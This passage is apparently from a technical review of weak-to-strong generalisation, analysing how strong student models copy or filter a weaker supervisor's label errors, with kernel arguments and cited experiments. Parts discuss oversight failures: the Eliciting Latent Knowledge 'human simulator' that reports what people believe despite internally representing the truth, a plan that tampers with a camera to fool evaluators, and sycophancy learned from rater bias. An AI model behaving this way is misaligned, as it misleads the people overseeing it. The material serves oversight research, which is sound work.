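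With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. Some evidence also suggests that the loss works for the intended reason. Where the gap between the models was large, stopping training when performance on the true labels peaked would have added about 15 points to the PGR of plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

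### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt by stating the supervisor's verdict, for example "I think this is correct. What do you think?" A student could therefore imitate its supervisor perfectly by reading the last line.

| | PGR on the original tasks | PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
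| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

In kernel terms, the extra sentence adds one strong feature that equals the supervisor's label. All of the supervisor's error then lies in the student's dominant subspace, however complicated the error was before. The projection rule gives a gain of exactly zero, and the gain from plain training was very close to zero.

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the average gain was small and the spread was large. This is probably because the verdict is the easiest pattern to learn, so by the time the loss gives weight to the student's own answers, they mostly match the supervisor's.

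This result bears more directly on human supervision than any other in the appendix. With the same students, supervisors and mistakes, PGR was either 0.8 or close to zero, depending on whether the student could easily represent the labels its supervisor would give. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a newer paper on methods that don't need reliable labels, reports a similar pattern. All the prompting and probing methods it covers did worse when a feature unrelated to the truth stood out in the training data, although that experiment didn't hold the error rate fixed.

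### Later comparisons at a fixed error rate

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) repeated the comparison between a model's errors and random ones on medical images. The supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a model that matches images with text. The students were image classifiers that learned from its labels plus a small number of expert ones. For comparison, the researchers randomly corrupted expert labels at the same nominal error rate. They scored the students by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

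| Images | Error rate | Weak labels | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue, with or without cancer | 27.2% | 50,000 | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses | 20.5% | 5,000 | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 labels | 28.3% | 5,000 | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

The first row is the cleanest test because BiomedCLIP made the same yes-or-no classification that the students had to learn. Its own AUC was about 0.84, so the students trained on its labels copied nearly all of its error. Students trained on labels with equally many random errors did far better. In the other two rows, BiomedCLIP made only a coarse distinction (malignant or benign, abnormal or normal), which the researchers applied to all the classes. Part of the large gap on skin lesions therefore comes from missing information about the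 type of lesion, not only from the pattern of the errors.

On chest X-rays, random errors were worse. Xu and colleagues say this is because most of the findings are rare. If a finding appears in 2% of 5,000 images, randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 72 correct positive labels and adds nearly 1,400 false ones. The images that BiomedCLIP labels "abnormal" at least tend to have some finding. The result is compatible with the theory, in which random errors average out given enough labels, because 5,000 labels are evidently too few for a rare finding.

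Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, planted two kinds of error in the training data of a text classifier that picks from a list of options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Trained on clean labels, the classifier was 86.9% accurate. Changing 20% of the labels to a random wrong option lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Changing the same share to the option that models trained on clean labels most often confuse with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, nearly as much as the 8.7-point drop from 40% random errors.

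Each result with wrong labels comes from a single run. The researchers also used the test items to work out which options are confusable, which may exaggerate the difference. The confusable errors were only partly systematic because the researchers picked the affected rows at random. The right option was still by far the most common label, at about 80%, so a student with enough data should choose it either way. Confusable errors only reduce its lead over the next most common label.

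The same reasoning explains how a student can learn the right answers even when well over half of its labels are wrong. When there are many possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any particular wrong one. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that learned addition even when random numbers replaced up to 80% of the answers. Models trained on their own mistaken answers did worse than models trained on similarly accurate data with random errors.

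A model's own mistakes are not always so harmful. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) covers reinforcement learning on problems where the answer key sometimes contained the model's most frequent wrong answer. Results mostly stayed close to those with a clean key when up to 30% of the answers were wrong, and one model tolerated 70% in mathematics and science. The experiment had no matching condition with random errors. The wrong answers were easy for the model to produce, but they may have done so little harm because the experimenters chose the affected problems at random, which left the model no rule for predicting where the key would be wrong.

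### Preference labels

The results for reward models fit the theory less closely. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two models on about 160,000 pairs of chatbot replies after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some pairs. Random swaps mostly weakened the models' scores. For the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of the better and worse replies halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For the larger model, it halved at 33%. For a linear student with squared error, it would halve at 25%.

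Randomly swapping 30% of the labels also raised the correlation between a reply's score and its length, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29. The linear theory does not predict this increase, because random errors should weaken everything the student learns by the same factor.

Wu then swapped either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. The figures below show how often the smaller model, DeBERTa, preferred a different reply from the one it chose after training on the original labels.

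| Swapped pairs (30%) | Preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| Random | 20.4% |
| Largest gaps | 23% |
| Smallest gaps | 40% |

So the pattern of errors matters a great deal at a fixed error rate. But errors on close calls did the most harm here, whereas errors on unclear cases did the least in the tone example. Wu argues that a reward model learns disproportionately from close calls. Close pairs may also differ from the others in ways the model can detect, so that it learns a reversed rule for them. That can't happen in the tone example, which has only one feature.

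Errors on nearly equal pairs don't seem to be harmful in themselves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), another experiment on reward learning, randomly flipped 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels under a standard model of choice, in which mistakes are most likely when two options are nearly equal. The relationship between scale and performance stayed much the same as without noise. Under that model, every label is still more likely to be right than wrong, whereas Wu's targeted swaps made all the labels on the closest pairs wrong, so averaging could not correct them.

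### Simple rules and human mistakes

In most of these experiments, errors with a learnable pattern harm a student more than random errors at the same rate. The experiments show much less about how much of a human supervisor's error a student would copy. To plant an error, the experimenter has to write down a rule for it, and such rules tend to be simple. One rule plants errors on long prompts, and any language model can pick up prompt length from the text. Human errors can depend on several things at once, as when a person approves a flawed argument because it is well written, but only in subjects they know little about. A strong model might represent that combination less strongly than prompt length, or, after reading a great deal of human writing, more strongly. Planting errors on long prompts can't show which is true. Burns and colleagues made a similar point about their own label sets,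 noting that it is trivial to find errors from which students generalise well, but that those errors are unlike the human ones they wanted to understand.

In the SciQ probes and the prompts that contained the supervisor's verdict, the design guaranteed that the student could represent all of the supervisor's error, while in the tests with random flips it could represent almost none. The later experiments fall somewhere between, but none measured how much of the planted error lay in the student's dominant subspace before training. They therefore support the direction of the theory's prediction but do not test its main quantity, the copied share, at any value between the two extremes.

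## Does the prediction hold for larger students and full fine-tuning?

Xue and colleagues measured the features of real pretrained models before weak-to-strong training and used them to predict which supervisors would produce the best students. In one experiment, they fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter language model, so its features could change during training.

### A score that needs no labels

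The prediction uses a label-free measure that follows from the theorem, ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, which is the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can scale any pattern of labels. It lies between 0 and 1. When it is near 0, the student's dominant features express almost nothing that the supervisor's features miss, so the student should end up close to its strong ceiling. When it is near 1, the student readily expresses at least one pattern that the supervisor hardly expresses at all.

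Computing the score for a real model requires some ad hoc choices. Xue and colleagues kept only the directions in which a model's features vary by at least a fraction α of the largest variance. They replaced the effective penalty with an adjustable number β, since early stopping and the choice of training algorithm also act like a penalty. The student has its own α and β, and all the supervisors share another pair, which makes four settings. For the fully fine-tuned language models, they used the pretrained activations from every layer, because the last layer alone gave worse predictions.

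| Task | Student | Supervisors | Part of the model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties of molecules (three datasets) | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear layer on top |
| Basic moral judgements (two datasets) | NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into a list of features | 22 other models of this kind | Linear layer on top |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 language models with about 60 to 770 million parameters | All weights |

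The researchers trained a student on each supervisor's labels and measured the student's test error. In all three experiments, supervisors with higher scores tended to produce students with more errors, and the rank correlation was strong. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.) With Qwen-7B, the correlation was still around 0.6 under the worst settings they tried.

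The score also predicted the student's error better than model size did. Some molecule models of width 64 produced better students than others of width 128, probably because the narrower models had more pretraining. Among the smaller language models, neither the number of activations nor the number of dominant directions predicted the error well, but the score still did.

### What the correlation leaves open

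The correlation of 0.6 is unlikely to be due to chance. For 28 supervisors, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so 0.6 is roughly three standard deviations from zero. The supervisors aren't fully independent, since seven of them belong to one family, LaMini, but that doesn't change the conclusion much.

Tuning matters more, because Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations of settings for each of the Qwen-7B datasets and reported the best. The score can be computed without labels, but choosing the best combination requires labels to measure the students' true errors. The worst-case figure of 0.6 is therefore a safer guide than the headline results. The other two experiments used the same settings for every dataset.

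A bigger problem is that the supervisors differ in accuracy. The student is the same throughout an experiment, so its strong ceiling is also the same, and differences in its error should mostly come from the copied error, which is the supervisor's error multiplied by the copied share. If every supervisor had a copied share of 0.5, the most accurate supervisors would produce the best students, and any good measure of a supervisor's quality would predict the outcome. The score is partly such a measure because, as Xue and colleagues note, a more powerful supervisor's features cover more patterns, which tends to lower the score.

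Suppose, for example, that the score has a correlation of 0.8 with the supervisor's error, which in turn has a correlation of 0.9 with the student's error. Even if the score contained no other information about the student, its correlation with the student's error would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. These numbers are invented, but the paper doesn't rule out something like them, because it compares the score with size and dimension without controlling for supervisor accuracy. A better test would use equally accurate supervisors or check whether the score predicts the copied share.

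Keeping the student fixed also keeps P_s constant within an experiment, so a measure based only on what the supervisor's features cover might have worked just as well.

It is also somewhat surprising that a worst-case score works at all, because it doesn't depend on the task. Suppose the task is to judge a review's tone, and the student represents both tone and length strongly. Supervisor A has no feature for tone, and supervisor B has no feature for length. Both have a score near 1, but A's student learns nothing about tone while B's student is nearly perfect. If the score works anyway, a likely reason is that real models with poor features for one purpose tend to have poor features for others, which would again make the score a measure of general quality.

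The Qwen-7B result shows that features measured before training help predict the outcome of full fine-tuning. However, the model was trained for only one pass through the data at a low learning rate, so its features may not have changed much. A kernel description is most likely to work under these conditions.

### Does a stronger student filter more or less?

The answer depends on what makes the student stronger. Suppose it gains a unit-length feature g that is perpendicular to everything it already represents. Under the projection rule, the copied error grows by ⟨e, g⟩², the squared inner product of the supervisor's error e with g. The part of the truth f that the student can't express shrinks by ⟨f, g⟩². The student's error therefore falls only if ⟨f, g⟩² is larger than ⟨e, g⟩².

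Adding features in this way never reduces the copied error. Adding review length, which affects the supervisor's labels but not the truth, only does harm. Adding sarcasm makes no difference if the supervisor misses it entirely, because the supervisor's error along g is then exactly the missing truth. A richer student benefits only from features that the supervisor gets at least partly right.

Pretraining can also reorganise features, which is the main theoretical argument that stronger students filter more. A strong model may represent what matters for a task in a few directions, leaving less room for unrelated errors. In Dong and colleagues' analysis of estimation error, a student with plenty of weak labels copies about d_o/d_w of that error, where d_w is the supervisor's dimension. The overlap d_o can't exceed the student's dimension, so with a 100-dimensional supervisor, a 20-dimensional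 student copies at most about 20% of the estimation error, and a 4-dimensional student at most about 4%.

An experiment by Burns and colleagues fits this argument, although they didn't measure the features' dimension. Before training a student to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, they trained it to generate the conversations, without labels showing which replies people had preferred. They hoped this would make the relevant concepts more prominent in the student. The PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points with no change in the student's size, even when they gave the strong ceiling the same extra training.

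Burns and colleagues also compared students of different sizes. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to imitate and were trained without early stopping or any other special method. The researchers suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

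A student can agree with a supervisor's mistake without having copied it. If both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. Small students make more mistakes of their own, probably many of them on the same hard questions the supervisor gets wrong.

For example, suppose that of 100 questions the supervisor gets wrong, a small student would still get 40 wrong after training on true labels, and a large student only 15. If weak supervision adds 30 mistakes in each case, the small student agrees with 70 of the supervisor's errors and the large one with 45, although both copied 30. To find out whether larger students copy less, we would have to subtract the mistakes that each student's strong ceiling makes on the same questions. The published trend is good evidence that larger students end up with fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but weaker evidence that they filter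 more.

A very strong student should eventually filter out fewer of its supervisor's errors. With enough capacity and labels, it could represent the supervisor's whole way of answering, including the mistakes, and this would fit the labels better than the truth does. It is hard to say how strong the student would have to be. It would need to represent everything the supervisor uses and how the supervisor combines it. In a kernel model, it would also need to represent that combination strongly, or train long enough for a weak representation to suffice. Current students may be far from this point on some tasks and close to it on others.

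### What size can do without pretraining

Larger language models usually also have more pretraining and better features, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, left out pretraining. They used the same kind of random-feature networks that Oliveira and Paquette studied later, in which the supervisor's only flaw is having too few units. The student has far more units but no prior knowledge of the task.

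The student can still do much better than its supervisor. In one simulation, a student with 16,384 units learned from supervisors with 16 to 256 units. Errors were scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The best student error was about 1.18 × L^1.85, where L is the supervisor's error. For a supervisor with an error of 0.4, this gives about 0.22.

Making the student larger puts its kernel's directions in a useful order. In a very wide student, the irregularities of individual random features average out, leaving a kernel with clean directions. In the simplest version of the model, the eigenvalues of these directions match how much the inputs vary along them. If the true function lies in the strongest directions, stopping early lets the student avoid most of the stray patterns in its supervisor's labels.

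Medvedev and colleagues also prove a guarantee for other kinds of features. The share of the supervisor's error that lies outside the student's strongest directions is at least κ, a number computed from the two models' features. If the eigenvalues drop sharply after those directions and the student stops training at the right time, its error is at most about 1 − κ times the supervisor's. The guarantee assumes that the truth lies entirely in the student's strongest directions.

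A large student can still lose its gain if it trains for too long. In the simulations, the gain disappeared as training continued and the student began reproducing its supervisor's answers. This fits the argument about very strong students, though here the student's capacity does no harm if training stops in time.

There is also a limit on how much any such student can improve. For a supervisor with an error of L, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at least

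(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible student error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |

The limit applies to pretrained features as well as random ones, so better features can't give a student low squared error when its supervisor is nearly useless. Training a chain of students, each on the previous one's answers, weakens the proven limit but doesn't remove it. For a supervisor error of 0.4, the limit for a chain is about 0.05. These figures all concern squared error, and a student can have a squared error close to 1 and still get every sign right, as an earlier example showed.

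The limit has an important exception because it assumes that the student starts from zero, or that a penalty pulls it towards zero. Medvedev and colleagues point out that a student with a pretrained output layer may start out better than its supervisor, and can then stay better by any margin. In the Qwen-7B experiment, the researchers replaced the pretrained output layer with a new one, but a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot usually keeps the existing layer.

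### When the student learns its own features

The theory so far covers only training that changes the weights on the student's features, not the features themselves. In real fine-tuning, changing the features often improves performance considerably. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 72% by training a linear classifier on a frozen model's final-layer features with true labels, and 82% by fine-tuning the whole model.

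Moniri and Hassani analyse the simplest case, a single step of gradient descent. One part of the true answer depends on an easy direction in the input, and the other depends on a hard direction. In their example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, vocabulary is fairly easy to learn but specific to that language, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many tasks. After one step on true labels, the supervisor has learned the easy direction but not the hard one. The student already has the hard direction from pretraining, and one step on the supervisor's labels adds the easy one.

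This result is more hopeful than the sarcasm example, where the student gave no weight to what the supervisor missed. Here the hard direction is already in the student's weights, and one step is too short to erase it. Moniri and Hassani note that longer training on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget it. Their theorem describes which directions the weights contain but doesn't give the student's test error.

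In contrast, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) follows training over many steps. In its model, the reward (a score for how good a reply is) is the sum of several tasks, each depending on one direction. Pretraining gives the student a small subspace that contains each task's direction, but not the direction itself. The supervisor has specialised in one task. The student learns from a transformed version of the supervisor's scores, on inputs that lie mostly in the relevant subspace.

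Awano and Suzuki prove that the student finds the right direction for the supervisor's task. The number of examples it needs depends on the dimension of the subspace rather than the much larger input dimension. Under further conditions, the student also keeps the directions for its other tasks. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and 128-dimensional subspaces, the student's units for the supervisor's task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the true direction if they started with enough alignment and suitable signs. Units for another task kept an alignment of about 1 with their own direction.

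Here the student surpasses the supervisor by being able to do more tasks. The theorem doesn't show that the student becomes more accurate on the task it was taught, because the supervisor's error limits the guaranteed accuracy. The theorem also requires the supervisor's error to be at most about 1/√s for an s-dimensional subspace, ignoring constant factors, or 0.09 for the simulation's 128 dimensions. All of the supervisor's units must also point almost exactly in the true direction, which excludes a supervisor with a strong bias in some other direction.

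Oh and colleagues' student does correct its supervisor's labels when it stops training early, and they prove that with plenty of data it can correct every wrong label in its training set. They also tested their theory on pairs of handwritten digits, after dimming some digits and surrounding them with noise. The supervisors were about 86% accurate. The students were 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the supervisors with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The theory predicts this rise and fall, but the evidence for it is thin because the students' accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points over only five runs at each size.

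The supervisor's mistakes in this theory are also unusual. They occur on inputs where both signals are hard, and the supervisor's guesses there depend mostly on noise. The mistakes are repeatable, but they don't follow a simple misleading rule that the student could learn instead of the truth. Oh and colleagues also observed the damage from overtraining but didn't prove that it must happen.

### Can an error become a dominant feature?

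If students can learn new features from weak labels, they may also learn features that reproduce the supervisor's errors. An error that starts outside the dominant subspace could then move into it during training, and a calculation based on the pretrained features would wrongly count it as filtered out. The three analyses neither prove this nor rule it out. Their supervisors either lack part of the truth, are nearly correct, or guess where they lack the right features.

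Moniri and Hassani's one-step model suggests how this could happen. In the first step, the network mainly learns one direction, approximately the average of label times input. The true part of a label and the error contribute to this average in the same way. In the earlier example, the supervisor confused tone with length and gave the label 0.6y + 0.49ζ, where y is tone and ζ is length. If both are directions in the input, the student would learn a new feature in this step that mixes tone and length in those proportions.

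The table below shows what would follow. At first, the student represents tone with an eigenvalue of 1 and length with an eigenvalue of 0.001, and the effective penalty is 0.01. The student then gains a feature proportional to the supervisor's label and fits the labels again by ridge regression.

| Mean square of the new feature | Squared length error copied | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
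| 0 (features stay fixed) | 0.8% | 0.17 |
| 0.06 | 51% | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 92% | 0.38 |

The supervisor's squared error is 0.40, so the student loses nearly all of its advantage in the last row. Even a fairly weak new feature undoes much of the filtering, because the student had filtered out length only by representing it faintly. In this constructed case, the student gains the new feature all at once. In real fine-tuning, the outcome would depend on how quickly the feature grew and when training stopped.

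Burns and colleagues found some evidence that weak labels can also strengthen features for the truth. They fine-tuned models on weak labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting features with true labels. Its average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for one trained on the original features, an improvement that closed 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning on true labels. So training on imperfect labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's features. They didn't train a similar classifier to detect the supervisor's mistakes before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether those became easier to read too.

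## Are human errors the kind a strong model would copy?

### Why a student might imitate people

People's mistakes often follow patterns, and language models learn from human writing that contains those mistakes. A model that can predict what people will say must be able to express their wrong answers as well as their right ones. If it can express the wrong answers easily, human errors lie in its dominant subspace, and it will learn them when trained on human labels.

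Burns and colleagues list such copying as one way their analogy may fail. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so a model trained naively on those judgements might simply reproduce them. Pretraining on human text comes close to training a model to imitate people, but large models aren't pretrained to imitate small ones, so their experiments capture only part of this problem. They warn that this difference may make today's results look too good.

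Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the same worry two years earlier in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond, and people judge its plans by watching predicted camera footage. Some plans tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine although the diamond is gone. The developers therefore train a "reporter" to answer questions about what is really in the room, using people's answers as labels. The reporter could become a direct translator, which reads the answer from the system's own model of the room, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Both match the labels when people judge correctly, but only the human simulator matches them when people are mistaken, so any mistake in the training data favours it.

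In a kernel model, the outcome also depends on how strongly the student represents each rule. Let t be the truth (+1 or −1) and b what people believe, and suppose the labels always equal b. The student has one feature for truth, with a mean square of 1, and one for belief, with a mean square of 0.1. The ridge penalty is 0.01, the number of labels is unlimited, and people err equally often in both directions. Ridge regression then predicts a weighted sum of t and b.

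| Labels that are wrong | Weight on truth | Weight on belief | Student's answer where people are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.09 | Right |
| 1% | 0.65 | 0.33 | Right |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.66 | Wrong |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.79 | Wrong |

The student switches from translator to simulator when about 2% of the labels are wrong. If it represents belief as strongly as truth, 1% is more than enough, and the weights become 0.16 and 0.83. Lowering the penalty to 0.001 has a similar effect. So a student that can express human errors will copy them only if the errors are frequent enough, and its feature for them strong enough, to outweigh the penalty.

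There are other reasons to doubt that a student would copy every human error. People disagree with one another, and the same person may answer differently on different days, so part of human error should average out. Some errors may also depend on things that a strong model represents only faintly.

### Patterns in people's labelling errors

The clearest evidence that human errors are easier to learn than random ones comes from labels for photographs. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. Three workers labelled each image, and each worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. For comparison, the researchers made a synthetic set of labels with the same rate of each confusion, but placed the errors on random images within each class. If workers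 had labelled a certain share of trucks as cars, for example, the researchers gave the same share of trucks the label "car", but chose those trucks at random.

A standard classifier trained on one worker's label per image was 4.5 to 6 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the matching synthetic labels. The gap was 9 points on a harder set, which used a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, making 40% of its labels wrong. Since the human and synthetic labels had the same confusions between classes, the gap must come from which images within a class people mislabeled, such as which trucks they mistook for cars.

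The gap varies by dataset and training method. It was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, and one method designed to resist wrong labels did slightly better on CIFAR-10 with human errors than with synthetic ones.

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, studied individual mistakes in the same data. They trained 1,500 classifiers, leaving out a different random part of the images under study each time, so that they could check whether a classifier gave an image its wrong label without having trained on that image. If it did, it had copied the mistake by learning it from other images. This happened visibly more often with human errors than with synthetic ones.

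Many of these images also formed tight groups in the features of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions. One group contained deer that people had labelled as horses, though Lim and colleagues note that some may be moose. This suggests that strong models can represent such errors, but a group can be tight without a dominant direction separating it from the rest. A linear student might need many weak features to separate one small group of deer. Lim and colleagues plotted the groups but didn't measure how strongly the features encode them.

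Results on text are mixed. In *NoiseBench* (2024), on finding names in text, models fitted real labelling errors from the start of training and simulated errors much later. *AlleNoise* (2024) also reports that text classifiers memorised real errors more than synthetic ones. But in *NoisywikiHow* (2023), a text classifier generalised much better when trained with real errors than with synthetic ones at the same rate. These findings are compatible if real errors are easy to learn but fall mostly on unclear cases. In the earlier tone example, errors on the least clear reviews did the least harm.

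Some kinds of mistakes also pass to a student more readily than others. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compares a student model with the language model that labelled its training data. On new text, the labeller had also made a mistake in 79% of the cases where the student missed a name, and in 55% of the cases where the student put a name in the wrong category. The labeller isn't human, and some of the overlap must come from passages that are hard for both models.

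### Individual and shared mistakes

If a randomly chosen person labels each input, human error has two parts. The shared part is the average error people would make on that input, and it is systematic. The individual part is the difference between the labeler's error and that average, and it acts much like independent label noise if many people each label a small portion of the data.

On CIFAR-10, much of the error seems to be individual to each worker. All three workers gave the same wrong label for only about 0.5% of images. The published error rates imply that when one worker got an image wrong, a second worker did too in roughly 25% to 31% of cases, compared with 18% if mistakes had fallen on images at random. People therefore found some images harder than others, but most mistakes were not shared. No worker labelled an image twice, so we can't tell from the data whether the same person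 would have repeated a mistake.

Identifying an animal in a tiny picture is very different from judging an AI system's work, where people may be misled in the same way. They may also work under the same conditions, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. Developers often check label quality by whether raters agree, which would miss a bias that all the raters share. Shared conditions are a plausible cause of shared error, but the argument doesn't show how large the effect is.

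### Bias in preference labels

Labels that compare chatbot replies are closer to real oversight, and they contain several known biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that choosing the longer reply matches about 57% of human choices in two large datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this preference for length may be justified, since a longer reply can be more informative. The paper also names flattery and expressed confidence as features likely to accompany length, though there is much less evidence about confidence.

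Even the length bias may not be a simple rule. The human annotators in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, slightly preferred the longer reply when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. A student would need more than a feature for length to copy this pattern.

Researchers have also found biased labels by rechecking individual comparisons. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a search for labels distorted by length or flattery in a widely used dataset from Anthropic. Annotators who couldn't see the original labels disagreed with them more often on the pairs flagged by the search than on randomly chosen pairs.

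A bias towards agreement can survive even in a dataset that covers both sides of every debate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that raters may reward a reply for endorsing whatever view the prompt expresses, so they favour opposite answers when prompts lean opposite ways. These errors don't cancel, because the student can learn that agreement is good. To learn this, a kernel needs a feature that multiplies the prompt's view by the reply's view, much like the product features in the spurious-correlation theory.

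However, a bias in the trained model doesn't always come from copying. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined data used to train several reward models. When only one of two replies was formatted as a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote replies to add one feature at a time, such as jargon, vagueness or extra length, and had both people and reward models choose.

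On these rewritten pairs, people slightly disliked the added features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36). The models' preference for lists was closest to people's, so that bias looks more like ordinary copying.

Ridge regression can produce a bias like this even from perfect labels. Suppose that list formatting has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and that the labels equal quality exactly. A student that represents formatting strongly (mean square 1) and quality weakly (0.01), with a penalty of 0.01, gives quality a weight of 0.43 and formatting a weight of 0.28, so its predictions of quality depend partly on formatting. We would have to compare a model with a strong ceiling trained on reliable labels to find out how much of its bias came from its supervisors.

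### Popular belief and truth inside a model

To copy a common misconception while still representing the truth, a model needs separate features for the two. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests this with historical beliefs, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. It compares false statements that a historical figure would have accepted with false statements that the same figure would have rejected. For Darwin, the first group includes the claim that light travels through a substance called the ether.

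A linear probe told the two groups of false statements apart with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to that of a truth probe (cosine −0.003), which gave both groups low scores. So the model's features encode whether people once believed a statement separately from whether it is true.

Because of this separation, a student can learn the truth without the misconception if its labels are correct. But if the labels contain the misconception, the student has a feature that fits just that error. Whether it copies the error then depends on the feature's strength. Probe accuracy is a poor measure of strength because a probe can detect a very faint feature as long as it is consistent. Sturgeon and colleagues also rescaled the model's activations before fitting their truth probe, which removes some of the differences in strength that matter to a kernel.

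Fine-tuning can make a model express false beliefs while barely changing how it represents the truth. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 300 answers in the style of a historical figure, it took on the role almost perfectly, but the figure's false beliefs moved only 5% of the way from false to true on the truth probe's scale. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result for models that imitate a reliable labeller, Alice, in some prompts and an unreliable one, Bob, in others. Probes trained on Alice's answers still recovered her answers in Bob's prompts, even though the models gave Bob's answers there. Both results fit the human simulator, which gives wrong answers even though its internal features distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

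The truth may also be easy to represent within a single task. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that two to eight dimensions were enough to separate correct from incorrect statements in 11 language models. On popular misconceptions, probes of these internal features did far better than measures based on the models' output. However, a probe trained on one dataset was close to guessing on others until the researchers trained it on several datasets together. A student might therefore learn the truth on questions that people can judge but fail to carry it over to questions that fool them.

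### Similar mistakes and weak-to-strong gain

If supervisor and student already make the same mistakes, weak-to-strong training has less to correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the figure is 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

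The researchers trained 12 supervisor–student pairs on 15 language tasks, using Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. The more similar the two models were before training, the smaller the gain, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so similarity still mattered, but much of the original correlation reflected differences in accuracy.

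Their breakdown of the results also gives a rough measure of copying. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling got right, the students were right 71.9% of the time, so they made about 28% of the supervisor's avoidable mistakes. Unlike the earlier comparison of students of different sizes, this measure leaves out questions that the strong ceiling got wrong. The students also learned from the supervisor's strengths, correctly answering 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling got wrong.

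Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. This is a concern if models supervise each other, but it is only indirect evidence about human errors, although they mention earlier work in which image models trained on more data made more human-like mistakes.

The similarity between a strong model's answers and people's is also different from the share of human errors the model copies. Before training, the model may correctly answer a question that people get wrong, which makes the two look dissimilar. But if the model also has a strong feature for what people believe, training on their labels could still teach it the wrong answer.

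### Measuring the copied share

The evidence so far shows that human errors have patterns and that models can represent some of them. We still need to know what share of those errors a strong model would copy, and we propose the following procedure for measuring it.

A researcher would need inputs with both human labels and reliable answers. Subtracting the answers from the labels gives a column of errors, e. If P is the projection onto the d dominant directions of the strong model's kernel for the N inputs, then

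copied share = ‖Pe‖² / ‖e‖²

As with independent label noise earlier, errors unrelated to the inputs have an expected copied share of d/N, which is 1% for 500 dominant directions and 50,000 inputs. If the copied share of human errors were 20%, the student would copy 20 times as much squared error from people as from random errors of the same size.

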